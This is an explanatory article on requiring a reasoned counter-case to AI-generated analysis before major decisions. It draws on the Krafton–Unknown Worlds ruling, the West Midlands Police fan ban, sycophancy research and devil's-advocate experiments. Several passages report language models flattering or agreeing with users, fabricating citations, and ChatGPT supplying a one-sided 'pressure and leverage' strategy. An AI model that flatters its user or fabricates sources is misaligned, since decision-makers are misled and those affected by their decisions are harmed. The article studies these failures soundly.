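# Requiring a case against AI-generated analysis before high-stakes decisions

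## What a required counter-case is and what problem it addresses

Before a company or public body makes an important decision, someone usually writes an analysis of the options and recommends one. Increasingly, that writer is an AI system. To guard against acting on a bad recommendation, the organisation can require a second document, the *counter-case*, which sets out the strongest reasoned case against the preferred proposal and is finished before anyone makes the decision. The whole required step of producing, checking and answering the counter-case is a *disconfirmation review*. Whether the review works depends partly on the AI and partly on how people respond to criticism.

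### A plan its reader wanted

A contract dispute in Delaware shows the problem in unusual detail. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million, and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of operations, and Krafton could fire them only for cause. By May 2025 a sequel was nearly ready for its first public release, and Krafton's finance team expected sales to trigger a further payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the contract was a bad deal. Will (2026), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, reconstructed his response in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*

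On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that firing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not get rid of the payment and might bring a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". He then asked how Krafton should proceed if it could reach no deal with the studio. ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", with a "pressure and leverage package" and a roadmap for each scenario. It recommended locking down the studio's publishing rights on the game stores, telling fans that quality came first, and preparing papers for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month, and on 1 July it sent all three leaders their dismissal letters. In March 2026 Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract. She put Gill back in charge, extended the period in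 which the studio could earn the payment, and left damages to a later phase of the case.

The strategy summary that Will reproduces is orderly and confident, and it lists only actions. It doesn't estimate the chance that Krafton would lose in court or compare the strategy with the cost of paying. Kim had asked how to win the fight, so the assumption that it was worth having went untested. His worry about the payment had some basis, since Krafton's own analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million, less than half of the projected payment. But a director who read only the summary would have missed evidence on the other side from inside the company. Krafton's creative director had looked at the latest version of the game and thought it better to release it that year. Another employee told a colleague he was starting to think people wanted excuses not to pay.

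AI-generated analysis sometimes cites sources that don't exist. A parole board in Tasmania relied on a document citing non-existent court cases when it barred a woman from claiming her innocence in the media, according to The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*. Careful reading of the prose gives little protection because language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out. Models are also prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the view their user has expressed.

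### What sets a counter-case apart

Fact-checking tests whether each statement in an analysis is true. This is useful, but some people skip it. In iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, a South African minister admitted that his department had skipped it before publishing a draft policy with fabricated citations. Even an analysis that passes a fact-check can mislead because of what its writer never looked for.

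In October 2025 West Midlands Police recommended that no visiting fans attend a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, later found several errors in a written report from the force. One was a past match against West Ham that never took place, which an interviewee traced to a search with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. A fact-checker could have caught that error in minutes. However, the force wrote the report after the local safety group had already decided against admitting the fans, and the spoken briefing at the group's decision meeting did not repeat the errors (though Cooke thinks some of them were in the commanders' minds). Fact-checking also would not have fixed a gap in the force's evidence. The force had asked Dutch police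 about the fans, after serious disorder at a match in Amsterdam, but had apparently not asked police anywhere the club had played more recently. A speaker in a parliamentary debate carried by Westminster Brief named Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, where matches had been more peaceful. Anyone writing a serious counter-case to the ban would have wanted to ask police in those countries.

A disconfirmation review is much stricter than asking a model for general feedback. The *critic*, the person or AI system that writes the objections, has to argue against the recommendation itself, and whoever favours the plan has to reply before going ahead. A model asked "What do you think of this plan?" can praise the plan, tidy its wording or list a few small risks. The person asking can then ignore the answer and try a different question, which is more or less what Kim did.

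Someone writing a counter-case for Krafton might have argued that the contract allows dismissal only for things like fraud, a felony or gross misconduct, and that wanting to release a game in August is none of these. They might have added that a court could therefore reverse the dismissals, and that by then Krafton would have spent heavily on lawyers, angered the game's fans and perhaps still have owed the money. Kim would have had to write down which step of this argument was wrong, or change the plan.

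A critic who is required to object may be tempted to raise *false objections*, which seem serious but challenge a point on which the analysis is sound. So the review has to check the counter-case as well as reply to it.

Security red-teaming is similarly adversarial but has a different target. A security red team tries to break into a network or a building, or to make an AI model misbehave, and then reports the weaknesses it found. Such a team might have told Krafton whether an outsider could read Kim's chats, but it would not have assessed whether firing three executives was wise. People also use "red team" more broadly, for any group told to think through alternatives that others have dismissed, and such a group may well write counter-cases.

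### Ways of getting someone to disagree

A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against a view, whether or not they believe the objection. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where it was the popular title for the promoter of the faith, an official who had to argue against making a candidate a saint.

Practitioners of *dialectical inquiry* list the assumptions under a plan, reverse them, and build a complete rival plan on the opposite assumptions, so that the decision-maker can compare two worked-out proposals. At Krafton, a devil's advocate would have attacked the takeover, while a practitioner of dialectical inquiry would have drawn up an alternative, such as a plan to release the game in August, pay whatever fell due and keep the founders on good terms.

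*Authentic dissent* is disagreement from someone who really holds the opposing view. Park's warning looks like an example. Managers can invite such dissent but can't assign it, and it doesn't always reach them. The employee who suspected excuses, for example, told a colleague instead.

An *independent review function* is a person or body outside the team that made the analysis whose job is to examine it critically. Unlike the other arrangements, it is a permanent part of the organisation, and its staff may use any of the other methods. An AI system that objects because someone told it to is more or less a devil's advocate, however good its objections are.

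### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Requiring a counter-case is a response to some ordinary habits of mind, including confirmation bias. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports that the police inspectorate describes this bias as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes. In police work, it typically means seeking evidence for a view already formed. Cooke concluded that it had influenced both the content of the West Midlands assessments and how strongly the force pressed them, and that the recommendation needed "greater challenge and consideration" inside the force.

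*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over other evidence, or without looking for any. Confirmation bias can make this worse. Someone who already favours a plan asks a leading question, the model answers it as put, and the answer feels like independent support even though it mostly reflects the person's own view.

Researchers call it *overreliance* when people follow AI advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* when they reject advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that *appropriate reliance* requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

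| | Person follows the analysis | Person rejects the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **AI analysis is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI analysis is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

These terms describe behaviour, not trust. A person may distrust a system and still rely on it for lack of time, so a survey in which people report more scepticism after reading a counter-case would not show which box of the table they had moved to. A good result does not prove good judgement either. Raees and Papangelis observe that someone who simply complies with an accurate system will perform well without being able to tell good advice from bad, and such a person has no protection when the system errs.

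A check that makes people distrust everything usually doesn't improve their decisions. Suppose an AI system writes 100 analyses, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a decision is good if the manager follows a right analysis or rejects a wrong one. A manager who follows all of them makes 80 good decisions. If an alarming review then leads the manager to reject half of the analyses at random, the manager follows 10 wrong analyses instead of 20, and the review looks successful if only overreliance is measured. But the manager also rejects 40 right analyses, and the number of good decisions falls from 80 to 50.

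More generally, let *p* be the share of analyses that are right, *h* the share of wrong analyses that the review leads people to reject, and *f* the share of right analyses that it leads them to reject. Compared with following everything, the review gains (1 − *p*)*h* good decisions and loses *pf*. It helps only if

(1 − *p*)*h* > *pf*.

People must reject wrong analyses at more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones when *p* is 80%, and more than nineteen times when *p* is 95%. As AI analysis improves, false objections therefore account for more of the harm done by requiring a counter-case.

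This treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but in high-stakes decisions they often aren't. If acting on a wrong analysis does ten times as much harm as dropping a right one, then in the example even rejecting analyses at random is better than following them all. But the manager would do better still to reject all 100, and doesn't need a counter-case to see that. A counter-case is useful to the extent that it helps people tell right analyses from wrong ones.

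The table also simplifies real cases, because a language model's output can be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. ChatGPT's advice to Kim, for example, included seeking outside advice and leaving room to negotiate. A good review would have let him keep those parts and drop the lockout.

### Three questions for the evidence

People who recommend counter-cases, and people who scoff at them, often run together three claims that can come apart:

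1. Does the critic find real flaws?
2. Does the decision-maker respond, by changing course and not just the wording of the document?
3. Does the decision get better?

At Krafton, Park saw the risk of a lawsuit a month before the dismissals, and ChatGPT had initially answered that the payment would be difficult to escape. Kim went ahead anyway. Nobody had required him to answer these objections. Such a requirement might have changed his decision, or he might have asked ChatGPT to draft a reply and still sent the letters. Even a perfect record of finding flaws wouldn't show whether a critic changes decisions.

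A change of course, in turn, doesn't settle whether the decision improved. West Midlands Police had at first planned to accommodate the visiting fans, and reversed itself after speaking to the Dutch police and reading official Dutch reports. That is a decision-maker responding to unwelcome information, just as the textbooks advise, yet the force went on to overstate what had happened in Amsterdam. (Cooke criticised the case for the ban and the lack of challenge to it. He did not rule on whether a fair assessment would have ended in a ban too.)

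The third question, whether a counter-case improves decisions, is the hardest to answer outside a laboratory. An experimenter can set problems with known solutions and compare how often people solve them with and without a counter-case. But a board that drops an acquisition after reading a counter-case never finds out how the acquisition would have gone. If the board proceeds, the acquisition may succeed by luck even though the decision was foolish.

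## How an AI system is made to argue against a proposal, and when this should help

A one-sentence prompt can make a language model object to a plan. It takes more work to get objections that someone can test, and to get the decision-maker to address them. Researchers have tested several parts of the procedure below separately, but other parts are sensible habits that haven't been tested in experiments.

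In an invented example, a group of three hospitals asks an AI system whether to merge its three laboratories into one at the largest site. The analysis recommends merging. It projects savings of $2.4 million a year and estimates that a courier can bring urgent blood samples from the farthest hospital in 35 minutes. The planning manager who commissioned the analysis supports the recommendation, and the group's medical director has to decide.

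### A review from start to finish

1. The director records a first judgement and what would change it.
2. The manager lists the claims and assumptions that the plan rests on.
3. A colleague gives the list to a separate AI model without revealing which answer anyone prefers.
4. The colleague asks this model for the strongest case against the plan, with evidence that a person can check.
5. The colleague checks each objection.
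6. The manager replies.
7. The director rules on each objection in writing.
8. The director decides.

The director begins with a one-page description of the options, before she opens the analysis. She writes that she favours the merger, is about 75% sure, and would change her mind if urgent samples from the farthest hospital took more than an hour. Setting the limit now makes it harder to move later, when she may badly want the savings. Experimenters often ask for a first judgement. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), people first predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw an AI model's prediction. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes tests of designs such as making people decide before they see AI advice. It reports slightly less overreliance but no significant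 gain in performance. Writing down what would change one's mind comes from practice, not from these experiments.

The manager's list of assumptions has to be specific enough to challenge. A critic can check whether "the courier trip takes 35 minutes" is true, but can do little with "the merger is safe." A model can also help find assumptions that nobody wrote down. The Good Men Project, an online magazine, published a prompt that asks for five unstated assumptions that would break a strategy if they were wrong. Here the model might add the assumption that technicians at the two smaller hospitals will agree to move. This step, too, is based only on practice.

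There is much better evidence for hiding the preferred answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 short factual questions to 14 models, with and without a user's opinion, which they phrased in 21 ways. Every model did worse when the user suggested a wrong answer. The most damaging wording, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", cut accuracy to 28%, 29 points below the score with no opinion. Attributing the wrong answer to another AI did less harm. These questions had known answers, unlike a decision about a hospital merger, but it still seems wise to keep "we think" out of the prompt.

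Simply telling the model not to flatter works badly. *SWAY* (2026), which tested six models, found that such an instruction can increase sycophancy. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge between parties, one of whom was the user. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, kept siding heavily with the user whatever the instruction. GPT-4.1 overcorrected and became biased against the user. A critic that overcorrected in this way would raise false objections.

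Hiding the preference completely is difficult, because asking for the case against the merger reveals that someone has proposed one. One technique from practice is for the colleague to ask for the strongest case against each option, in separate sessions, and keep the one the review needs. Another comes from The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026), which advises researchers to ask the open question first, then disclose their preferred answer and ask whether and why the analysis changes. If the model switches sides without a new argument, the user has learned something about the model but not about the plan.

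"Evidence that a person can check" means that each objection names the claim it attacks and the document, page or dataset that contradicts it. Models can find more errors when the prompt specifies what to compare. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two older open-weight models review them. The models caught 12% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22% when instructed to cross-check, for example by comparing numbers in the abstract with the results. When the models had no access to the figures, half of their reviews described them anyway, so a reference to "Figure 3" doesn't show that the model has used the figure.

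Suppose the model makes three objections to the merger. The first is that the 35-minute estimate comes from midday trips, even though winter night trips average 70 minutes in the courier's log, which the analysis cites. The second is a claim that health regulations forbid moving blood between sites, and the third is a prediction that half of the technicians will resign.

The colleague opens the log and finds that the night trips did take 70 minutes. She looks up the regulation and finds that it covers blood stored for transfusion, not test samples, so this objection is false. The model has offered no evidence for the resignations, so she marks that point as open. She could not have sorted the three objections this way from their wording alone. Severity labels don't help much either. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song had several models review work containing planted errors.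 Of the findings that matched no planted error, reviewers from outside the original model's family marked more than half as major or critical.

Accepting a counterargument without checking it is risky because people respond to arguments whether or not they contain new facts. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgement of a moral dilemma after reading an AI-written counterargument, even though the dilemmas gave them no record to consult. The experiment didn't test human-written counterarguments, which might have worked as well. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, distinguishes two ways an advocate can win. The advocate can raise a point that the judge would have missed, which may improve the decision, or present familiar points more convincingly,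 which adds no information. Readers need to check a counterargument to tell which of these it does.

In his reply, the manager concedes the point about night trips and proposes keeping a small laboratory for urgent tests at the farthest hospital, which reduces the savings to $1.9 million. He can use a model to help draft the reply, but he should sign it and give evidence for it, because a model can produce equally fluent arguments for a bad plan and against a good one.

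The director upholds the objection about travel time, rejects the one about regulations, and asks for a staff survey before anyone signs a contract. She writes a sentence explaining each ruling. Seventy minutes is over the limit she set for herself, so she turns down the original plan and approves the amended one.

Replies and written rulings are only a matter of practice, but there is some evidence against having another model make the ruling. Alharbi gave one model the AI reviews and the full papers and asked it to accept or reject each paper. It agreed with the conference's actual decisions 61% of the time, exactly as often as a simple rule that accepted every paper with an average AI score of at least 6 out of 10. Song also recalls a pilot in which a chain of AI reviewers could see one another's earlier conclusions and produced only sycophantic agreement. A named person can be sycophantic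 too, but the organisation can later ask her why she dismissed an objection that proved right.

### Choosing the critic

If the model that wrote the analysis also writes the counter-case, it should at least start in a fresh session. The protocol in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) is to export the finished document, discard the conversation that produced it, open a new session with only the document and a review prompt, and carry the findings back. The prompt covers factual accuracy, internal consistency, fit with the intended setting, possible misreadings and omissions.

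Song planted five errors in each of 30 AI-written documents, scripts and pieces of code. Reviews gained points for finding these errors and lost points for other findings. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh-session score to count as a difference. So asking the same chat for a second review is a bad idea, but it isn't clear that a fresh session beats asking once. A fresh session also excludes whatever the user has told the model, which matters because *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that earlier interaction often makes models more agreeable.

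The reason to use a different model is that a model tends to accept reasoning like its own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge problems with known answers, and had models judge one another's solutions. They measured a checker's usefulness by its *verifier gain*, which is the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts minus the share among all answers. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or closely related models.

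There is less evidence for longer documents. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song found that one review by the original model and one by a strong outside model together caught 57% of the planted errors, against 43% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strong outside model caught nearly as many as the mixed pair, so the outside model's strength may matter more than its different origin. A cheap outside model did no better than the original. Outside models also wrongly flagged as nonexistent some tools and features that the original model recognized, perhaps because their training data differed. The hospital's best choice is probably a strong model from another developer, in a fresh session, with the relevant source documents attached.

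The critic can write its objections once or take part in the discussion. Chiang and colleagues built both versions for three-person groups, using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The one-off critic opened the discussion with three criticisms of fewer than 20 words each and wrote nothing more. The interactive critic classified each message as analysis, a question or neither. If the message was analysis, the critic checked whether the speaker agreed with the position it had to oppose, then wrote a sentence or two challenging the speaker's reasoning.

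An interactive critic can challenge a weak reply, but it keeps making new claims faster than anyone can check them. A one-off critique suits a formal review better because it gives the manager and the director a fixed list to answer. The hospital could still let the critic respond once to the manager's reply.

Someone also has to decide what the critic should oppose. Some of Chiang and colleagues' critics opposed the AI's prediction, because groups tend to follow AI advice even more than individuals do. Others opposed the group's majority view, as a devil's advocate traditionally does, so that the unpopular view got a hearing. If the hospital's managers like the AI's recommendation, both kinds of critic oppose the same thing. If they dislike it, a critic that opposes the AI gives them more reasons to do what they already wanted, while a critic that opposes the managers defends the AI. In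 a disconfirmation review, the critic should oppose whatever the organisation is about to do. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives a prompt like this for choosing among job applicants. The model identifies the group's current favourite, picks a rival, and makes a strong case for the rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts about either applicant.

The director could read the counter-case before or after she forms a first judgement. Reading it first might fix her attention on the objections, and she would never know what she would have thought without them. Reading it afterwards might make her defend a position she has already taken. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists that supports reading it afterwards. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a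 conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. If the director privately writes down her first judgement, along with what would change it, she should find it easier to back down.

### Imagining failure, and declining to recommend

In an AI *pre-mortem*, the model assumes that the plan has failed and explains why. The Good Men Project's version tells the model to imagine that 12 months have passed and the project was "an absolute failure", then write a report on the five most unexpected reasons. The hospital's colleague would ask the model to look back on a year in which the merged laboratory collapsed and explain how it happened. The model might describe a courier company that went bankrupt in January, or a flu season that produced more samples than the only remaining analyser could handle.

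Unlike a request for a list of risks, a pre-mortem prompt doesn't let the model answer that the risks look manageable. It also gets the model to look beyond the claims in the analysis, which helps when the analyst has left something out. But because the model has to describe a failure, it will produce a plausible one for a good plan as readily as for a bad one, with no indication of how likely it is. These stories are best used as a source of assumptions to check. If the model writes that "the courier company went bankrupt", the colleague can add the company's solvency to the manager's list of assumptions and then look at its accounts.

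The Good Men Project claims that the method gets round a model's tendency to flatter, but offers no test of this. The experiments on human pre-mortems don't test it either, because the people in them did the imagining themselves. The article also recommends giving the model a role, such as a sceptical finance chief or a reluctant customer, and finally asking it to rewrite the idea to avoid the problems it found. In a disconfirmation review, the rewriting has to wait until someone has decided which objections are valid. Otherwise the model may change a sound plan to meet a false objection, or play down a real one.

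Miller's *evaluative AI* makes no recommendation. He compares two friends, one who always announces the right decision and then justifies it, and one who asks what you are proposing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks decision aids should behave like the second friend. His sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three most likely, without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can do the same for any other condition.

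For the hospitals, such a system would set out the evidence for and against merging the laboratories, keeping all three, and merging them but leaving a small laboratory behind for urgent tests. The director would see the third option from the start, instead of discovering it through an argument. She would also have no AI recommendation to follow blindly. But nobody would have to answer objections, and she could skim the evidence and choose the plan she liked all along. Miller concedes that people who ignore a machine's explanations may also ignore its evidence, and that weighing every option is tiring. He recommends the format for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time.

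Early tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that it improved decisions but slightly increased underreliance, while Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found equal accuracy but steadier standards of evidence. Evaluative AI withholds recommendations, but Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that a model should help users think more widely and still give a recommendation if they ask for one and it knows enough. Once an organisation has a recommendation, it is too late for evaluative AI to keep it out of people's minds, so a counter-case is the more natural tool.

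### What a critic is worth

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 out of 100 analyses are flawed and 80 are sound. Suppose also that a critic raises a serious objection to 70% of the flawed ones and 30% of the sound ones.

| | Critic objects | Critic stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Sound** | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| **Total** | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Before hearing from the critic, the director should assume a 20% chance that an analysis is flawed. If the critic objects, that chance rises to 14 out of 38, or 37%, and if the critic doesn't, it falls to 6 out of 62, or about 10%. So even with this fairly good critic, most of the analyses that draw an objection are sound. In Lu and colleagues' terms, the verifier gain is about 10 percentage points, because about 90% of the analyses that pass are sound, compared with 80% of all analyses.

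What the director should do depends on the costs. Let accepting a flawed proposal cost 3 units and rejecting a sound one cost 1. If *q* is the chance of a flaw, accepting costs 3*q* on average and rejecting costs 1 − *q*. Rejection is cheaper when

3*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, when *q* > 25%.

Without a critic, *q* is 20%, so the director should accept everything, at an average loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.60 per proposal. With the critic, she should reject a proposal if the critic objects, since 37% is above the threshold, and accept it otherwise. She then loses 1 unit on each of the 24 sound proposals she rejects and 3 units on each of the 6 flawed ones she accepts. That makes 42 units over 100 proposals, or 0.42 per proposal.

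If a unit is worth $1 million, the critic saves $180,000 per proposal, which would pay for a lot of checking. But the saving shrinks quickly as false objections become more common. In the table below, the critic's success rate with flawed analyses stays at 70%.

| Share of sound analyses that draw an objection | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Average loss if every objection leads to rejection |
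|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 26% | 0.58 |
| 60% | 23% | 0.66 |

If the critic objects to 50% of sound proposals, it saves only $20,000 per proposal, and the review might cost more than that. The break-even point is 52.5%. At 60%, an objection leaves the chance of a flaw below 25%, so it should no longer change the decision. A director who still rejected proposals because of the objections would do worse than one without a critic. The critic finds the same number of real flaws in every row, so a test that counted only those flaws would not show the difference.

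An even worse case is easy to create by accident. In the legal study mentioned above, each model wrote five arguments for each side of all 15 disputes because it was instructed to. A critic instructed to object will likewise object to all 20 flawed analyses and all 80 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw after an objection is still 20%. The director can therefore learn nothing from the counter-case's existence, length or confident tone, only from its content once someone has checked it.

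So when a review requires a counter-case every time, the 70% and 30% have to describe objections that survive checking. This is why checking matters so much. The critic that objects to 60% of sound analyses is useless on its own. But if a colleague can refute its objections to half of the sound analyses it objects to, without dismissing any real flaws, the rate falls to 30% and the average loss from 0.60 to 0.42.

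The calculation leaves out a third choice, which is to amend the plan. The hospital director did this and gave up $500,000 a year in savings. A cheap amendment that removes a possible flaw can be worth making even if the chance of that flaw is well below 25%.

### Adding a second critic

The critic in the example misses 30% of flawed analyses. A second, equally good critic would catch 70% of those if its mistakes were independent of the first critic's, so both would miss only 9% of flawed analyses (0.3 × 0.3).

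Independence is a strong assumption, because two reviewers may make *correlated errors*, which are mistakes they tend to make on the same cases. Suppose the first critic misses 30% of flaws and the second catches only a fifth of those. Then 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of flaws still get through, and the hospital has paid for a second critic to catch only 6% more. The second critic could catch 70% of all flaws when working alone and still catch few of those the first one missed, so its added value depends on how well it does on the flaws the first critic missed.

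AI critics are likely to miss some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. An organisation can measure this overlap by planting errors in old analyses and giving a second critic only the analyses whose errors the first one missed. A human colleague may add more than another model if she knows things that no model has read, such as what the roads to the farthest hospital are like in January.

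A second critic also adds false objections. With two independent critics that each object to 30% of sound analyses, 51% of sound analyses draw at least one objection. If the director rejects a proposal whenever either critic objects, her average loss is 0.46, up from 0.42 with one critic. If she rejects only when both object, it falls to 0.38. When only one objects, the two signals cancel out and the chance of a flaw is back at 20%. But counting objections makes sense only if nobody has checked them. If someone checks the courier's log and finds night trips of 70 minutes, the objection holds even if the second critic didn't raise it.

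## Experiments on devil's advocates and dissent among people

Management researchers began testing assigned objectors decades before AI models could produce counter-cases. They usually compared this method with the *expert approach*, in which managers decide based on staff experts' analysis and proposal, and nobody argues the other side. An organisation that acts on an AI system's analysis without a review is taking much the same approach, with a model in place of the staff experts.

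### Assigned objectors and plain expert advice

In a typical experiment, people read about a company's problem and recommend a strategy. Some see only the experts' analysis, while others also see a devil's advocate's critique or a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, a 1984 experiment, participants received this material in writing or on videotape. They could not question the critic, much as a manager cannot question the author of an AI-written counter-case.

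A 1990 meta-analysis of experiments by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people who had a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't, according to the summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003). This is the best reason to expect an AI critic to help, since devil's advocates don't have to believe what they argue.

It's less clear whether devil's advocacy beats dialectical inquiry, the rival-plan method. In an experiment by Valacich and Schwenk (*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, 1995), groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice alone. But in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers running simulated companies planned better for the long term with dialectical inquiry and preferred it. Schweiger and Finger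 (*The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, 1984) suspected that features of the task had biased many early comparisons.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from 50 years and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and had no boss present, whereas the case studies followed practising managers working on their own companies' plans under real leaders. Perhaps the rival plan produced in dialectical inquiry is more useful to people who know the business well enough to judge it. Case studies also lack control groups, so these companies might have done as well with a different method.

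In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking. Groups that argued made better recommendations and worked from better assumptions, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to go on working together. This matters when the people who argued over a plan have to carry it out. The dissatisfaction may lessen with practice. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner repeated the comparison over time with middle managers and found that experience made groups faster and improved members' reactions.

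### Role-play and sincere disagreement

Most of these experiments compared an assigned objector with no objector. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, wanted to know how an assigned objector compares with someone who really disagrees. She describes her two main experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*.

In 1998 she and three graduate students sat people in groups of four at a table with partitions and had them discuss a personal injury case by computer. Each group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone's initial choice was below $150,000. The researchers had scripted the messages that each participant saw from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in some groups, but argued for high compensation in others.

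Some participants believed that this dissenter was giving a sincere opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were word for word the same in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original view. The role-played objection seems to have prompted them to rehearse their reasons for it.

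That experiment left the devil's advocate's real opinion unknown, which might have been the problem. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one known to agree with it. Groups discussed a management problem over eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same script each time, and participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

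Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference, whatever people knew about the advocate's beliefs. Even in the third version, where the advocate believed what she was arguing and everyone knew it, having been asked to argue for it removed the benefit.

These results don't show that devil's advocates are useless or harmful, though they are often read that way. Nemeth and her students counted thoughts in one experiment and rated solutions in the other, and neither experiment had a correct answer. A person who lists more reasons for her own view may still choose correctly, and the experiments that Schwenk combined suggest that assigned objectors improve choices.

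In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar gap between real and assigned disagreement when they studied what information groups looked for. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less likely to look for support for the option they favoured. Appointing a devil's advocate did less to prevent this bias than real disagreement did.

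Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups allocate money over several rounds to see whether they would keep backing a losing option. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate did this less. At Krafton, a critic assigned to attack the takeover might have helped most by supporting Maria Park, who already had doubts.

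### When everyone starts out wrong

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement helps a group even when nobody in it has the right answer. Each of their 135 three-student groups had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates.

The best candidate, C, had seven good points and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good points and six bad ones. Every student saw all the good points of A, B and D, but the bad points were split up so that each student saw only two per candidate. For C, each student saw three of the good points and all three bad ones. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because a group can discover the best option only by combining what its members separately know. In a pretest, 87% of people with all the information chose C, compared with 11% of people with one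 student's share.

The students memorised their information, privately named a favourite, and then joined a group.

| Before the discussion | Number of groups | Share choosing C |
|---|---|---|
| All members had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |

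Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. The members of one group that agreed from the start compared favourites, found that they matched, and stopped without mentioning any information.

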